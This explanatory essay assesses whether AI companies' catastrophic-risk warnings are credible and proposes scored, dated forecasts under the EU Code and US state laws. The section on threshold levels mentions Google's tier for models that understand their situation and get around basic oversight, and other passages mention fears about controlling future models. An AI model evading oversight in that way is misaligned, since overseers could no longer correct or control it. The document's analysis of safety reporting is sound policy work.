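The Next Web argues that publishing research and calling for coordination "costs nothing". One counterargument is that companies have also given up sales and time, for example when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and OpenAI paused work on Astra. An Anthropic spokesperson also said the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

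Costly precautions, such as holding back a model, are evidence that a company believes its warning, though perhaps weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that holding back a model costs $200 million and that the company expects a disaster to cost it $10 billion. By the cost-loss rule, the company should hold the model back if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 2%. If the publicity from holding it back is worth $150 million, the net cost is only $50 million and the cut-off drops to 0.5%. An expensive precaution therefore shows only that the company believes the risk is above some level, which may be very low.

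A precaution can also cost a company less than outsiders assume. According to *AI #162*, Anthropic had described Mythos as "very expensive" to serve and was working to make it more efficient before any general release, so it may have lost few sales at first by restricting access. And a precaution may not be the company's own choice. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* quotes reporting that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers at the Trump administration's request, so that release shows very little about what OpenAI believed.

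Even a clearly sincere company can be wrong about a risk. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months, which annoyed many researchers, and then found that the risk from low-skilled attackers was less immediate than it had feared.

### Fears in private

Mills reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI sound more alarmed in private than their companies do in public, which would be surprising if the warnings were only marketing. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies spoke to Mills. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and that some want them to stop training new ones. In a post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the fear "is not a marketing stunt". Coxon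 added that many executives soften their language for the press.

This is good evidence against the theory that the companies invented the danger to sell products, but weaker evidence that the danger is real, because the sources work in or near the same two companies, hear the same arguments and see the same test results. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, two dozen sources would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter, and Mills doesn't say how many employees disagree. Most of these fears are about whether people can control future models, so they provide little evidence about whether a particular model has crossed a threshold in biology.

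### Remarks, papers and findings

Critics often combine very different statements into one record of failure. Jones's list of unfulfilled predictions includes Bill Gates on the end of spam, Mark Zuckerberg on the metaverse and Elon Musk on Mars. None of these is relevant to how well Anthropic's biology team interprets test results. Even statements from the same company can differ too much to be judged together.

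| Statement | What it predicts | Can anyone score it yet? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, February 2019 | People could misuse convincing generated text | The ability, yes; the harm, only loosely |
| OpenAI's system card, November 2025 | Models will reach High in hacking "in the near future" | Yes, if "near" means within a year |
| Anthropic's paper *When AI builds itself*, June 2026 | AI is approaching self-improvement beyond human oversight | No, because it gives no date |
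| Post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | A more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Not before 2036 |

Hubinger's estimate is personal and isn't based on any test of a model. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years leaves a 99% chance of surviving the first year, so getting through 2027 without a catastrophe will provide almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right. If the catastrophe does happen, nobody will be left to record it. A finding in a system card rests on stated tests of a named model, and later tests can contradict it. Giving both kinds of claim a single credibility rating would let a company's specific findings lend credibility to its executives' speculation, or let the speculation discredit the findings.

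Critics also tend to leave out the companies' hedges. Retellings of GPT-2 rarely mention OpenAI's doubts about its own decision, and press reports on its December 2025 post about hacking changed "could" to "likely". But hedges also protect the companies. If a company says a model "may" be dangerous and expects forgiveness when the danger doesn't appear, it can't also claim credit for foresight when it does.

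### The charge that companies warn too little

Other critics accuse the companies of understating the dangers, since finding that a model has crossed a threshold can delay its release or make it more expensive to run. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that companies report strong scores without explaining why those scores indicate safety.

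OpenAI rated o3 below High in biology although, according to Stein-Perlman, it matched or beat experts on three of four tests and the fourth was becoming too easy. Google reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. Anthropic had also said, when discussing an earlier model, that one biology test could no longer rule out danger. It then used that test for Claude 4 without mentioning this.

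Stein-Perlman also thinks that weak elicitation makes models look less capable than they are. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from one Claude model and 0.24 from its successor. METR had got 0.51 from the older model. The gap between the two testers' scores was ten times the gap between the two models' scores, though Anthropic cautions that its results and METR's aren't directly comparable.

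A model's chance of success also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds on one try in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and an attacker who can check the results needs only one success. When Google allowed several attempts on its only test of AI research, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

These are serious faults in the reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and also found transparency limited in some areas. But a badly supported conclusion can still be true. Other researchers raised a Meta model's score on one set of hacking tests from 5% to 100%, and Stein-Perlman says the model still had no dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI's judgement of o3 may have been right too, since novices with access to models of that generation,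 including o3, did no better on the main measure of the 2025 laboratory trial than novices without it.

A company could be guilty of both charges if it talks freely about future dangers, which does it little harm, but gives the model it is about to sell the benefit of the doubt. Part of OpenAI's record fits this pattern, since it repeatedly predicted that models would soon reach High while placing its newest model below that level. But its precautions with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex don't fit, because a company trying to protect its products had no need to take them. Those precautions didn't stop either release, though, and even the Critical finding on Astra came only two days before that model went on sale. Nobody has yet seen whether a company will announce that a finished model has crossed a threshold when doing so would keep it off the market for months.

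## What a good warning should contain and who should keep score

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI promise to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. California and New York require AI companies to disclose safety policies and risk assessments, but not forecasts. None of these rules requires a company to publish a probability and an end date with a warning, so a good standard has to borrow from them and add those two requirements.

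### The European duty to forecast

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to fulfil them. Signing is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls the Code the default way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. The experts who led the drafting expected the safety chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement hosted by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

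Under the Code, a company divides each major risk into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and gives its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

The Code accepts either a probability distribution or a plain range of dates, so a company can comply by writing "6 to 18 months". If month 18 passes and no model has crossed the threshold, nobody can tell whether the company had claimed a 50% or a 95% chance.

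METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, has a more precise format for forecasts. It has blanks for the probability of exceeding the current tier within a given number of months, and for the dates by which the company sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of exceeding it. In one of the sample tiers for hacking, a model succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. METR kept the forecast section when it revised the template in November 2025.

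No company appears to have published a completed forecast of this kind. In its April 2026 framework, Google explains how its alert thresholds work but gives no dates for reaching further levels. Companies may have unpublished estimates, because signatories give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework but have to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce risk. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so regulators have had little time to act against a company that left out its estimates.

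The Code also tells companies to leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their risk assessments, and one of its examples is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company can't know how accurate its past assessments were unless somebody has kept a record of how they turned out.

### What California and New York require

California's law, SB 53, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as risks of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic responded with a separate compliance framework that sorts models into tiers for hacking, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency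 Services, usually within 15 days.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*. The act borrows heavily from California's law. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish its intended use, any restrictions, a summary of the risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators. The list of required disclosures in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* doesn't include a forecast, so a developer could comply without mentioning its next model.

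Both states also require large developers to send regulators a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says these summaries are due every three months, unless the regulator agrees to another schedule. They would be a good place for forecasts. If each summary included the probability that a model will cross a named threshold in the next quarter, five companies would supply 20 forecasts a year. Each company's forecasts would cover separate periods, as hazard scoring requires, and the record would include quarters when nothing happened.

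### Levels below the main threshold

In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), to its Frontier Safety Framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which Google updated that month, describes TCLs as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. The weapons TCL covers the same actors and scenarios as the weapons Critical Capability Level (CCL), but the harm is "significant but not severe". A second TCL covers models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight. Google has no TCL for hacking or manipulation.

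A model at a TCL isn't necessarily close to a CCL. It might make small chemical attacks easier without coming much closer to enabling a catastrophe, so reaching the lower tier is weak evidence about when a model will reach the higher one. The oversight TCL depends on what Google "cannot rule out", so it has the same weakness as other warnings in that form. Google aims to inform governments when a model at a CCL poses a serious unmitigated risk, but makes no similar commitment for TCLs.

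*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes levels that would measure progress towards a threshold more directly. It starts from Anthropic's decision to place Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but to add protections anyway. The post argues that thresholds like CB-2 bias companies towards finding that a model has not crossed them, because a company can support that finding by pointing to one missing step, while the opposite finding requires evidence about the whole process of making a weapon, which nobody can ethically test.

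The proposal would keep the main thresholds and add levels for particular bottlenecks, based on things companies can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how much human correction a model needs. Companies would commit in advance to which results would trigger more protection. It leaves setting the levels, the hardest part, to experts.

Intermediate levels would also help with scoring, since each one adds an event that either happens or doesn't. The gain is limited because the same errors can affect several levels. By the effective sample size formula, forecasts about three levels with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.5 independent forecasts.

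### What companies' policies leave out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially by adopting practices that others already have.

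Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, often because it used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Some companies weakened their commitments between versions, and without a log of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the revisions were sensible. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

These grades measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. They also depend on the graders' judgement and on a standard that one of the paper's authors had helped propose. The gaps still match the problems in the warning record, where thresholds lacked measurable tests, wording changed between warnings, and issuers judged their own forecasts.

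### "On the cusp", rewritten

In February 2025 OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of the High threshold for biology and that it expected them to cross it "in the near future". It could have written the same warning as follows. The probabilities are illustrative and are not estimates of what OpenAI believed.

| Part of the warning | Entry dated 25 February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Event | Novices with an OpenAI model complete three core laboratory tasks significantly more often than novices with only the internet |
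| Resolving test | A randomised trial of 190 people for each period below, using the strongest OpenAI model released in that period |
| Probability for models released March to August 2025 | 10% |
| Probability for September 2025 to February 2026, if no earlier model has passed | 15% |
| Probability for March to August 2026, if no earlier model has passed | 20% |
| New evidence since the last warning | Scores on named biology tests, beside the previous model's scores |
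| Action it justifies | Have filters and monitoring ready before the next major release, because 10% is above the company's 5% cut-off |
| Expiry | 31 August 2026 for new models, 30 April 2027 for the last trial result |
| Who resolves it | A named laboratory group with no financial stake in OpenAI |
| If no trial takes place | The entry closes as unresolved, whatever safeguards OpenAI has applied |

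Together, the three probabilities imply a 39% chance of a crossing within the 18 months (1 − 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8). In METR's format, the date by which the chance of a crossing reaches 10% would be six months away, and the date by which it reaches 50% would be more than 18 months away. The 5% cut-off comes from the cost-loss rule. The last trial has eight months to report because the 2025 laboratory trial took about that long.

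The trial has to be large enough to answer the question. If 7% of novices succeed without a model, researchers need about 95 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a tripling of that rate, and about 300 in each group for the same chance of detecting a doubling. At the 2025 trial's cost per participant, the smaller trial would cost about $2.4 million and the larger about $7.5 million.

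The forecast should be for the trial's result, because a trial can miss a real effect. Suppose OpenAI thought there was a 50% chance that a model would triple novices' success and a 50% chance that it would make no difference. It should then forecast about a 41% chance that the trial will find an improvement, because the trial would miss a real tripling one time in five and would very occasionally find an improvement by luck.

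The line for new evidence may be the most useful in the table. When OpenAI repeated its warning word for word in April 2025, this line would have required it to list what the o3 results added or admit that they added nothing.

### When to lower or withdraw a warning

If the first period passes without a crossing, the chance of one in the remaining two is 32%. If the second also passes without one, the chance of a crossing in the last period is 20%. The company should publish these lower figures unless it has new evidence of danger.

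A company should also update a warning when the evidence for it changes. For example, on the day OpenAI lowered o3's ProtocolQA score, it should have revised any warning that relied on that score. If a company rewords a threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2, it should leave the old entry open under the old wording and start a new entry for the new wording.

The Code (Samwald et al.) requires the company to list, in its report on each model, the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. A similar rule would work well for warnings. The issuer could state in advance what would lead it to lower the warning, such as a trial that found no benefit to novices. Issuers would then find it harder to explain away good news.

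A warning should lapse on its expiry date unless the issuer renews it with current evidence. US terrorism alerts have worked this way since 2011. To withdraw a warning, the issuer publishes a probability below the cut-off and the reason for the change. Safeguards can stay in place after a warning ends, because a company may have other reasons to keep them.

### Who should keep the record

Companies learn about their models first, so they have to write the entries. They can keep an honest log if they want to. Anthropic publishes a list of its safety goals with dated notes on each revision and completion. In a note from July 2026, it admits that it doesn't expect to finish one goal in the next few months. But Anthropic decides when it has met a goal, and a company can easily edit a log on its own website.

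Regulators would be harder to ignore. The AI Office already receives unredacted frameworks, and the Code requires companies to keep detailed descriptions of their tests for at least ten years after a model's release. Somebody could use those documents to score forecasts long after the forecasters have left. However, the AI Office must keep commercial information confidential, and a company may be less frank with an agency that can punish it.

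Independent evaluators can publish more freely, but they depend on companies for access. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* shows what outsiders can conclude from public evidence. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably hadn't crossed CB-2, but found that the decision relied too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts. They also suspected that one automated test had failed to draw out the model's full ability. This second opinion is useful, but it doesn't settle the question because the reviewers ran no decisive test of their own.

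In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) want independent bodies to help set the thresholds, monitor models and warn when models approach them. They point out that food and drug makers are not the sole judges of their products' safety. They also doubt that industry groups can do this job, because AI companies provide nearly all of those groups' money. They are right about the conflict of interest, but an outside body that set the threshold, issued the warning and judged the result would also have one.

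The company should write the forecast, a public institute should store a dated copy that nobody can change, and an evaluator named in the entry should decide the outcome. The institute should also keep the full list of tested models, since fair scoring depends on it. If no suitable evaluator exists, the entry should say that the company will judge its own forecast, so that readers can give the result less weight.

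Finding evaluators will be hardest in biology. SecureBio published *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* after the public had lost and regained access to Anthropic's model Fable. The paper argues that the episode showed how few institutions are equipped to make such decisions deliberately and explain them. It predicts that improvised decisions will be more dangerous in biology than in hacking, because biological ability is harder to observe and measure.

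### Findings that cannot be published

Some evidence would help attackers, and some would help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for removing evidence from METR's assessment. New York lets developers redact their reports to protect trade secrets or security, but they must justify each redaction and keep records.

The forecast rarely needs the same protection. An attacker can't learn how to make a weapon from a 15% chance of a crossing within six months, and no one can infer much about a launch date from a six-month interval. A company could publish the probability, the deadline and the type of test, and deposit the full reasoning with the institute. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed text, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. When the outcome is known, the evaluator can publish "confirmed" or "rejected" without the details.

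Secrecy also needs a time limit. Under the Code, companies generally can't delay publication of outside evaluators' findings on released models by more than 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase the risk or there is a similarly exceptional reason. A six-week delay is acceptable for a permanent record but too long for an urgent warning like the one about Astra.

### Objections to a stricter standard

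Readers may think somebody calculated a number like 15%, when it is mostly judgement. Rounding removes most of this false precision and loses very little accuracy. Under the Brier score, rounding to the nearest ten percentage points raises a forecaster's expected penalty by at most 0.0025 (0.05²). If a reader takes a vague phrase to mean 30% when the issuer meant 80%, the expected penalty rises by 0.25, a hundred times as much. Issuers can also state what the number is based on, such as a trend, a survey or the opinion of five employees.

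Legal risk is a more serious objection. Suppose a company publishes a 40% chance that its next model will help novices make weapons, releases the model with safeguards, and somebody gets around them. Lawyers would quote the forecast to show that the company knew of the danger. The Code adds to the problem by requiring a company to act before it proceeds if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable. That is a sensible safety rule, but it gives companies a reason to publish a low number.

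The state laws themselves are a smaller threat. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer above the $500 million line. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the RAISE Act, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the act gives private citizens no right to sue. Lawsuits under other laws could cost developers far more.

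Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to stay vague by protecting honest forecasts. The Code already provides that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and it accepts that information about future developments may change. A similar rule could stop courts from treating a good-faith forecast as an admission of fault, provided the company took the action it had named. Without that condition, a company could announce a danger, ignore it and still be protected.

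Companies might also choose tests because they give quick answers. In November 2025, OpenAI could have forecast that a model would soon score 90% on its capture-the-flag challenges. Anyone with the results could have checked that forecast in a day, but the score wouldn't have shown whether the model had crossed the High threshold for hacking. The laboratory trial in the rewritten warning has the same problem to a lesser degree, since a model could meaningfully help novices without tripling their success.

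A company can guard against this by making two forecasts, one for a measurable trial and one for whether an outside panel will find that the model has crossed the threshold as worded. If it gives 39% for the trial and 60% for the panel, readers can see that it expects the trial to miss some of the danger. The trial forecasts would build a track record sooner, and the panel's findings would show over time whether success on the easier trial carried over to the threshold itself.
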